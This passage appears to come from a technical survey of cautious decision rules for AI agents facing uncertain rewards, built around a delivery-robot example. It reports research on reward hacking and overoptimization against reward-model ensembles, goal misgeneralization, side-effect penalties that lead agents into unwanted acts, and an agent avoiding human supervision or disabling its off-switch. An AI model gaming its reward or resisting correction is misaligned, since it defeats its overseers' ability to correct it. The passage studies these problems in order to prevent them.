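The tail average belongs to the same family of rules. The average of the worst 20 percent equals the lowest expected score that can result from changing the probabilities without raising any of them more than fivefold. For the short way, the worst such change raises ruin from 10 to 50 percent and the mildly bad case to 50 percent, which gives −17. A robot that uses this rule is therefore protected if it has underestimated the chance of ruin by a factor of up to five.

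An agent is more cautious when the tail it averages over includes only a small share of cases, the worst ones. In the corridor, the robot stays put if that share is below about 13 percent, goes around if it is between there and 85 percent, and crosses if it is higher. At 100 percent, the tail average is the expected score.

A percentile would be a poor substitute. The short way scores 6 at the 20th percentile, the best of the three actions, because a percentile doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are.

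Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied the tail average to rewards learned from demonstrations. Their agent maximizes a blend of two rules:

λ × expected score + (1 − λ) × tail average

The designer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to suit the task. A driverless car that meets an unknown object in the road should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot on an unfamiliar floor pattern faces less risk. With a 20 percent tail, our delivery robot would cross only if λ were above 0.95. The blend can be written as a linear program, which a laptop solved in a few hundred seconds for problems with thousands of states.

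In one test, the agent maintained factory machines that age through four states. Replacing parts was expensive. Doing nothing was cheap on average but occasionally very costly, especially for older machines. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible reward functions and used the worst 1 percent as the tail. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail while lowering the expected score only a little.

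A second test was closer to the blue covering. The agent saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares, in which the demonstrator stayed on white squares. It then had to reach the exit from an area the demonstration never covered, where the shortest path crossed red. With λ = 0 and a 5 percent tail, the agent took the shortcut, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the longer path used more of them. When Brown and colleagues instead scored each policy relative to the demonstration, the agent avoided red entirely, so the choice of zero matters for the tail average too.

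Both versions did better than a method that ignored risk and a worst-case method, which avoided red but moved so randomly that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. The comparison scored the methods using the agent's own probabilities over rewards, so it shows that the agent acted well given those probabilities but doesn't show that they were accurate.

Using the tail average does not have to make an agent cautious everywhere. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up, points out that an agent can imitate the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the reward and still outperform the demonstrator where it is confident about which states are good or bad.

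### Keeping regret small

Minimax regret needs no reference action. Adding 100 to every score in the ruinous column raises the best score in that column by 100 too, so the regrets stay the same. The units still matter. If we divided the ruinous column by 10, the largest regrets would be 4 for the short way, 6 for the long way and 10 for staying put, so the robot would take the short way.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies the rule to agents whose reward is known only to lie within certain limits. Regan and Boutilier prefer it to the worst-case rule because it penalizes a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. It also guarantees that no other action beats the long way by more than 6 points, whichever column of the robot's table is true.

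Regan and Boutilier also used regret to decide what to ask. Their agent knew an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state, and it asked yes-or-no questions about whether a reward exceeded some value. It chose questions based on how wide the gap between the bounds was and how often the relevant policies would use that action. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100 on average. About 68 percent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the gaps, remained at the end, but none of it affected the decision. Likewise, the robot's doubt about whether the covering is ordinary or mildly bad does not affect its decision.

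They then compared the two rules on a problem of allocating computing resources to two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. The regret-based agent brought its regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 percent of the rewards. An agent that chose its policy and questions by the worst case asked about 68 percent of the rewards and ended with worse policies. In the random problems, the regret-based agent even got better worst-case scores, except at the very start, because its questions were more useful. A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers, so the results don't show how well people would answer such questions.

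Minimax regret is harder to compute than the worst case. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best single policy is NP-hard if the policy may not use randomness or memory, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The paper also studies agents that prepare several policies and learn which situation they are in just before they act. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. The delivery robot could prepare one plan to cross and another to stay put. Its regret would then be zero in every column if an answer arrived before it had to move, but it would still need a single plan if none arrived.

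Under minimax regret, adding an option the robot would never choose can also change its choice among the others. Suppose the corridor has an alarm button that summons a repair crew. Pressing it scores −20 if the covering is ordinary, −5 if it is mildly bad to cross, and 12 if it is a coating that has not set. The largest regret is now 52 for the short way, 13 for the long way, 12 for staying put and 30 for the alarm. The robot therefore stays put, but without the button it would have taken the long way. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* rejects minimax regret partly because each option's value depends on all the others. In the investment example, *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* found that the minimax-regret policy settled on early returns and failed to adapt when returns changed.

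### Regret during training

Designers can also use regret before deployment, to reduce the number of situations in which the agent pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well as one that learns to go to the cheese. If only one maze in a thousand distinguishes the two goals, training on the average score barely penalizes the wrong one. An adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret will keep choosing those where the cheese is elsewhere, until the mouse learns to look for it.

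Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are rare enough, a policy can be close to optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal. They also prove that a policy within a small margin of the minimax regret will score within the same margin of the best possible score on any mix of mazes from the same family.

The experiments used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless the share was around 10 percent. In the third, 1 percent was enough. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal in the corner game at 1 percent. The strongest method, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible score in each, did well in all three games at every share tested. When the same method had to estimate the best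 score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

The researchers also trained agents against an adversary that minimized their score instead of maximizing their regret. In the corner game, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the mazes this adversary collected, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents performed poorly everywhere. An impossible maze has the lowest possible score but no regret, because nothing the mouse does makes a difference.

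This is strong evidence against using the worst case as a training target, but it doesn't settle what the delivery robot should do. The method needs a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes, and the robot has no such signal for the covering.

### What belongs in the plausible set

Worst-case planning and minimax regret depend only on which rewards are in the plausible set, not on how probable each one is. Adding a reward to the set can only lower an action's worst score, and as Lutz and colleagues note, adding possibilities can never reduce the minimax regret. If staying put always scores zero, adding rewards can therefore move a worst-case planner toward staying put but never away from it.

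One absurd reward can push a rule to full caution. Suppose the designer includes a reward under which any delivery scores −1,000, and gives it a probability of one in a million. Worst-case planning and minimax regret now both keep the robot where it is, and would do so even if someone confirmed that the covering was harmless. The expected scores fall by only about 0.001, and the long way's tail average falls from 1 to 0.995, so the rules that use expected scores and tail averages still choose as before. But if any delivery scored −10 million under that reward, each route's expected score would fall by about 10 points, and the robot would stay put under all four rules. A designer who uses expected scores or tail averages therefore needs to limit how extreme a score can be.

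Leaving out the true reward is more dangerous. If the set lacks the ruinous column, crossing has the highest expected score, worst score and tail average, and no regret. Every rule therefore sends the robot across without any warning.

The agents that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested planned for the worst case within a random sample of rewards, so their caution depended on the sample size. If ruin has a probability of 10 percent, a sample of ten rewards will miss it 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 will miss it about 0.5 percent of the time. A sample of 50 will almost never include a one-in-a-million calamity. Sampling therefore makes a worst-case planner sensitive to probability, which weakens Harsanyi's objection. But the level of caution then depends on a computing budget that may have been set without regard to risk.

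Worst-case planning is easiest to defend when the designer has chosen the set of candidate rewards carefully, can't tell which are more likely, and has a default action that gives up little reward. If the agent has rough but meaningful probabilities, the tail average would work better, because it lets the designer choose how large an error to guard against. Minimax regret suits an agent with a credible set but no probabilities and no obvious default.

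### Declining to rank the actions

All four rules rank every action against every other, a requirement economists call completeness. Robert Aumann thought it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, according to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). An agent with incomplete preferences can use a set of scoring functions and prefer one action to another only when every function scores it higher.

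If the family of scoring functions is the robot's three columns, the robot has no preference among its three actions, because none beats another in every column. It can still rule out options such as going around twice, which scores 3, 2 and −2 and is worse than going around once whichever column is true. Planning with many scoring functions is computationally hard, so *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives each outcome a single rank instead. A preferred outcome always has a lower rank number, but an outcome with a lower number isn't always preferred, because the two may be incomparable.

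Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people should also be able to say that two options can't be compared. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers without offering this option. Someone who weighs two competing values might then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the machine would treat the inconsistency as a mistake. In their model, a machine that interprets human choices this way, and has no doubt about what the person wants, will always avoid human supervision. If people can report that options are incomparable, a rational person no longer appears mistaken, and handing over the decision is never a clearly worse option for the machine.

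When the actions are incomparable, the robot in this model remains undecided and takes no action. Benavoli and colleagues expect it to hand decisions to a person more often because learning several scoring functions adds uncertainty. That works when someone is there to decide. At night, an undecided delivery robot would stand in the corridor, as it does under worst-case planning when staying put scores zero. If the designer instead let it take any action that no other action beats in every column, it could drive straight across the covering.

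## How can an agent avoid situations its reward never judged?

Worst-case planning protects the delivery robot only if its set of plausible rewards includes one under which crossing the blue covering is ruinous. The second cautious rule measures how far a situation is from those the reward was learned from and counts that distance against an action, so it doesn't need a list of rival rewards. The robot's designer doesn't have to foresee that the covering might be a floor coating that hasn't set. If nothing like it appeared in training, that alone is a reason for the robot to go around it.

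Designers can measure how far a situation is from those the reward was trained on by training several reward models and seeing how much they disagree. They can also have the agent plan with a deliberately low estimate of the reward, or keep its behavior close to that in its data. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

### Training several models and comparing them

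A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts how much people would like an outcome. Developers often train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

where r is the reward. An ensemble is a group of such models that share a task but start from different random settings. On familiar cases the data pull their scores together. On unfamiliar cases nothing does, so a wide spread suggests that the data never covered the case. An ensemble also needs no model of how designers choose rewards, unlike the posterior uncertainty in inverse reward design.

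Suppose the robot has three reward models, with scores shifted so that staying put is zero in each.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | 9 | 9 | −6 | 4 | −6 | 50 |
| Long way | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine such scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus λ times the variance. Liampas applied the same variance penalty to sampled rewards.

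The robot crosses if it uses the average score and goes around if it uses the lowest. With λ = 0.1, crossing scores −1 and the long way scores 2.8, so the robot goes around, as it does for any λ between about 0.02 and 1.5. With a larger λ it stays put, even though the long way scores at least 1 under every model.

The shift to a common zero matters here too, because each model can add its own constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a training term that pulls each pair's scores toward zero.

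The three ways of combining scores are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula describes an adversary who can shift weight toward the lowest-scoring models but incurs a penalty for doing so, scaled by β. It gives the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is near zero. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For the short way, the full formula gives 1.3 at β = 10 and −4.9 at β = 1.

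The variance version can penalize too heavily. At β = 1 it scores the short way at −21, far below any of the three models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71 percent for five models and, by the same formula, 100 percent for three.

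### What a lower bound guarantees

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin for error, set so that the true value is probably higher. Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward of action a and u(a) its margin, and suppose that every true reward r(a) lies within its margin. If the agent picks the action a with the highest r̂(a) − u(a), then for any other action b

r(a) ≥ r̂(a) − u(a) ≥ r̂(b) − u(b) ≥ r(b) − 2u(b)

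The chosen action can therefore fall short of b by at most twice the margin on b, however large the errors on other actions. An agent that picks the highest estimate lacks this guarantee, because its loss also depends on the margin of the action it picked, which may be the one its reward model overrates most. This matters when an agent learns from fixed data and can't try actions out, because pessimism then guarantees that it does nearly as well as the best option its data cover well.

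With three models, a simple margin is a multiple of the standard deviation of their estimates. At 1.5 standard deviations, the lower bounds are −6.6 for the short way, 0.9 for the long way and 0 for staying put. The robot therefore takes the long way, which is better than staying put if the true values lie within the margins. But the short way could be worth as much as 14.6, so the robot might be giving up almost 14 points. The theory guarantees little about good options missing from the data.

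It also assumes that the margins are right. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a margin for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

u = √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

Here h lists the features of an answer, Σ measures how much those features varied in the fine-tuning data, and B limits how wrong the weights can be. One unit of a feature with a variance of 4 adds a margin of 0.5√B, while one unit of a feature with a variance of 0.01 adds 10√B. The margin is therefore twenty times larger for the feature that hardly varied in the data.

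*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) applies a similar approach directly to preference comparisons. It builds a set of plausible preference probabilities for each pair of answers, then trains the language model to do as well as possible under the worst member of the set. It sizes the set with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to make a set contain the truth at a chosen rate. With standard conformal prediction, that rate holds only while new cases resemble the held-out ones, and the blue covering does not resemble them. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that worst-case sets computed from preference data allow for having too few comparisons, but not for blind spots that a reward model inherits from its earlier training.

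### Staying close to the data

An agent can also be cautious without estimating its uncertainty at all. Developers routinely train language models to maximize

expected reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy and π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the new policy's actions, and it is zero when the two policies match. The best solution gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/τ).

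Suppose the reference policy crosses unfamiliar flooring on 1 percent of trips, goes around on 89 percent and stays put on 10 percent. Using the average scores from the table, the robot crosses on 3 percent of trips with τ = 1 and 99.6 percent with τ = 0.1. If the reference policy never crosses, neither does the robot, whatever the value of τ. The chi-squared penalty that Liu and colleagues used has the same effect.

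This penalty does not depend on how reliable the reward is. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it restrains the agent even where the reward clearly supports a change. It can also fail to restrain the agent in a new place, because it compares two policies in the same situation, whether or not that situation is new. If the reference policy drives straight down every corridor, the robot can drive straight over the blue covering without any penalty.

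It is also uncertain whether keeping a model close to the reference policy makes later training safer. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three levels of closeness, then trained each version further using an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as closeness increased. Three settings are too few to establish a trend, and the coefficient that set closeness also changed the penalty in the later stage. The proposed explanation depends on the closer versions choosing words less randomly, but the measured randomness was almost identical across the three. The result is a reason to test the assumption that closeness makes later training safer, but only weak evidence that it is false.

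Designers must choose how strong to make each of these penalties. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a fixed penalty requires careful tuning and may restrict exploration once the agent can gather new data. Its method trains a range of policies, from optimistic to pessimistic, and chooses among them in each state.

### Tests on language models

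Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, all trained on the same data. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and in some tests they flipped a quarter of its preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it rated highest. This method, called best-of-n, gives an overrated answer many chances to appear. Choosing answers by the ensemble's lowest score, or with a penalty for variance among its scores, did not lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Choosing by the average score did lead to it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality over a single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

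When Coste and colleagues trained the language model against the ensemble instead, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell. Using both the ensemble's disagreement and closeness to the data therefore worked better than using closeness alone.

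Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data. They trained five base models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two built on different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles that mixed base models did better than those that shared one. In a summarization test at the largest scale, the best-of-n summary beat the original model's summary 90 percent of the time with a mixed ensemble, 87.3 percent with a shared base and 85.3 percent with a single reward model. Averaging an ensemble's scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and using the lowest score was generally worse.

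Training several large models also takes more memory and computing, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out, so later work has looked for a signal from a single model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so its error measures unfamiliarity:

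score = estimated reward − λ × squared prediction error

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent when the system chose among 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1 percent. The penalty also helped on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K. On those tasks, accuracy at 512 answers was 1.7 percent with the reward alone, 11 percent with both and 22.1 percent with the penalty alone, so when the reward model is bad enough, an agent does better by ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer.

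This signal partly detects format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, but the answer had also ignored the required layout. A more accurate predictor made the method worse, because it could predict the features of unusual answers too. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n, but only for linear rewards and under strong assumptions.

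### Discounting rewards when models or people disagree

Reward models can agree about a case on which people do not. Uncertainty-aware reward discounting, or UARD, counts both kinds of disagreement against an action. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-run value, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of ratings from three annotators. In the experiments λ was 2 and the two weights were 0.5, which makes the denominator 1 + σₘ + σₕ.

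If the annotators' standard deviations are 2 for crossing and 0.6 for going around, then with the averages and standard deviations in the table, the delivery robot's score is 4/10.1, or 0.4, for crossing and 3/3, or 1, for going around. But nobody has rated the blue covering, so in a truly new situation the robot could use only the models' disagreement.

Dividing by the uncertainty also keeps a positive score positive however large the uncertainty is, so if the long way were blocked, the robot would cross the covering rather than stay put. It moves a negative score toward zero, so a bad action scores higher as uncertainty grows. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty grows covers only positive averages. The variance penalty avoids both problems.

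Singha tested UARD on grids where an agent should reach a goal worth 10 points but can also collect 4 points per visit from traps that the hidden true reward penalizes. In a separate test, raising the noise in annotators' ratings from 0 to 30 percent increased the average number of safety violations from 6.2 to 23.4 for standard methods, but only from 0.3 to 0.4 for UARD.

This safety reduced the agent's reward. On the largest grid, UARD earned an average of 1.23 points per episode, while DQN, a standard learning method, earned 165.87. UARD visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for DQN. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding traps, and most of DQN's points did come from them. However, an agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned about 8 points, after losing 0.1 for each of 18 steps, so UARD gave up useful reward as well.

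On the smallest grid, UARD's true return was −4.0, the return for wandering all 40 steps without reaching anything. Its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but these two figures differ by 13.1. The results support the claim that UARD avoids traps, but it is unclear how well it performs its task.

The annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give ratings five times as variable at the traps as elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore helped mark the places to avoid, but the method did not depend on it entirely. On the smallest grid, discounting the reward for the models' disagreement alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and discounting it for the annotators' disagreement alone cut them to 9. Discounting for both cut visits to about zero. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without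 discounting the reward left 13.5 visits.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose the robot's three models learned from the same recordings, in which smooth, shiny floors were always safe to cross. All three might then give the short way a score of 8. The variance would be zero, the average and the lowest score would both be 8, and every ensemble rule in this section would send the robot over the covering.

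Eisenstein and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in every task they studied. Lists made up about 8 percent of the answers in their preference data for a helpful assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost their numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. Every reward model in each ensemble scored these changes higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model toward outputs on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

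Mixing model families has not solved the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the average of four judgments, its own and those of three models from other families. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why agreement can mislead. Suppose J models each have an error with variance s², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

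variance of the average's error = s² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = s² (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

The second formula assumes that the models have no separate offsets for each prompt. For three models with s² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

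As the models share more of their error, the ensemble becomes less accurate and its members agree more. Adding members helps only a little. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models are slightly less accurate together than two independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. The robot would see three scores of 8 if crossing were worth 8 and the models were right, but also if crossing were worth −40 and each model scored it 48 points too high. Searching through more options increases the danger because the search may find one that all the models overrate. The upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so going from 10 options to 1,000 raises the bound by about 73 percent.

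Starting from different base models reduces the correlation, though the gain in the summarization test was only a few points. A direct measure of unfamiliarity, such as Yu and colleagues' prediction error, can detect a new situation even when all the robot's models agree. It works only if the robot's sensors register the covering as unusual, and it would also make the robot avoid a harmless new doormat. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines pessimism about novelty with a mentor who can take over, but this requires a mentor to be available.

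The remaining option is to check the ensemble against evidence from outside it. Afrin and Shihab warn that a single noisy check is not enough, because its errors look the same as an error that all the models share. Two checks with independent errors, such as an exact test and a separately trained judge, make it possible to tell these apart. For the delivery robot, the designer could compare the models' scores with a hardness test of each floor and with the cleaning staff's damage reports. Someone would have to collect both for the floors the robot will cross before it works a night alone.

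## When is it safe to do nothing, or only what can be undone?

If the delivery robot's reward models all share a mistake, they can all score crossing the blue covering as the best action. A rule that permits only inaction or reversible actions could still keep the robot off, because the rule depends on what an action changes and whether anyone can undo it. The robot can apply the rule without knowing whether the owner minds marks on the covering, as long as it predicts that its wheels will leave them.

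One argument for this rule is that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before an agent arrives, so leaving it alone is tolerable. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vase that is still intact in a room where someone has been walking about, which suggests that the person took care not to break it. An agent that acts without knowing such preferences is more likely to spoil the arrangement than one that does nothing.

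The other argument is that people can correct a mistake later if they can still undo its effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated exchange in which designers write a reward, watch the agent act on it, and fix the errors they notice. Designers can redirect a factory robot that went to the wrong place, but fixing its reward won't repair an expensive machine it has already broken. An agent that keeps its options open can also still use a mentor's reply that arrives late.

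Both arguments have exceptions. Shah and colleagues built a method that infers people's preferences from the state of a room when a robot arrives. In one test, the vase stood far from any route the previous occupant would have taken, so the method could infer nothing from its being intact, and the robot broke it. Likewise, the delivery robot can learn little from an unmarked floor covering if nobody has pushed a cart across it. Some arrangements also need upkeep. In another test, a toy train stopped unless someone gave it a new battery within ten steps. Two methods that penalized change counted taking a battery as a side effect, and they let the train stop when the written reward didn't mention the train.

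### Three baselines and how they misfire

A ban on irreversible actions would rule out many ordinary jobs, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s is from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. Researchers have mainly used three baseline states, and each can give the agent a reason to do something nobody wants.

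The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent had to walk to a goal while a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so under some of the penalties the agent took it off the belt. In Shah and colleagues' tests, a robot penalized for any change to the scene immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving. With this baseline, the delivery robot might block workers who came to roll up the blue covering.

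A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses billions of coarse variables to compare the expected world with one in which nobody turned the AI on. Changes made by other people happen in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to block them, but it may have a reason to undo its own good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen and broken, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

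The third baseline, introduced by Turner and colleagues, is the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the current step. The agent incurs the penalty for a change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by reversing a rescue. But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by then it will break whatever the agent does. The usual remedy is to simulate the future if the agent did nothing after the drop, and compare it with the future if the agent had not dropped the vase.

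Even with this remedy, an agent may fail to prevent harm that its own earlier action will cause. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, and leaving it open adds nothing to it, so the agent leaves without closing the door.

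Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why these cases call for different behavior. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means to the task, but leave the vase intact, because saving it was the purpose of the rescue. The baselines they reviewed either allow both reversals or discourage both. They also warn that in environments where small disturbances grow, almost any action leads far from what would have happened otherwise, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one fails to prevent real damage.

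### Counting what the agent can still reach

The penalty also needs a measure, d, of how far the agent has departed from the baseline state. If d measures only the difficulty of returning to that state, it reaches its maximum as soon as return becomes impossible, so an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases incurs no further penalty for breaking the rest.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ on the best route from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, R is simply the probability of getting there at all. The measure is

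d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

where the sum runs over every state y and |S| is the number of states.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross the blue covering in one step, permanently marking the covering, or go around it in three. There are four states, since the robot can be on the near or far side and the covering can be clean or marked. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

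| State to reach | If it stays put | After crossing | After going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near side, clean | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Far side, clean | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Near side, marked | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Far side, marked | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |

Crossing makes both clean states unreachable, so its penalty before weighting by β is (1 + 0.73)/4 = 0.43. Going around makes two states slightly slower to reach, for a penalty of (0.27 + 0.09)/4 = 0.09. If the task reward is 10 for the short way and 4 for the long way, the robot crosses when β is below about 18, goes around when it is between 18 and 44, and stays put when it is above 44. With γ = 1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0. The robot goes around for any β above 12 and has no reason to stay put, because going around removes no options.

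In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner or sideways. It couldn't restore the exact starting state after either move, so a penalty based only on returning there was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter route by pushing the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box sideways under all three baselines. With the stepwise baseline, it also avoided the failures with the sushi and the vase. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work, because the researchers chose each β by how well the agent met the designer's true preferences, which a designer facing an ambiguous reward could not measure.

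A simple reward for reversibility works badly when the task itself requires irreversible steps, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in a 2020 paper. In two games, agents collected coins that then disappeared, and they could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where the boxes couldn't be retrieved. An agent rewarded for reversibility lost that reward as soon as it took a coin, so it caused as many side effects as an agent with no such reward, two per episode in one game and three in the other. An agent rewarded for remaining able to do other possible tasks caused none in the smaller game when it computed that reward exactly. When it used a neural network to estimate the reward, which was the only feasible method in the larger game, it averaged 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode in the two games.

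### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues define the adjusted reward as

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

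Suppose the delivery robot has three auxiliary goals, with these invented values.

| Auxiliary goal | Stay put | Cross | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the covering unmarked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fetch a parcel from the near side | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach a charger on the far side | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Crossing changes the values by 10, 1 and 1, for a penalty of 12/20 = 0.6. Going around changes them by 0, 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2/20 = 0.1. If the task reward is 10 for crossing and 4 for going around, the robot goes around when λ is between 12 and 40.

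The penalty also counts the improved access to the charger, although this seems harmless. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps more of its ability to pursue every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from resisting correction in this way.

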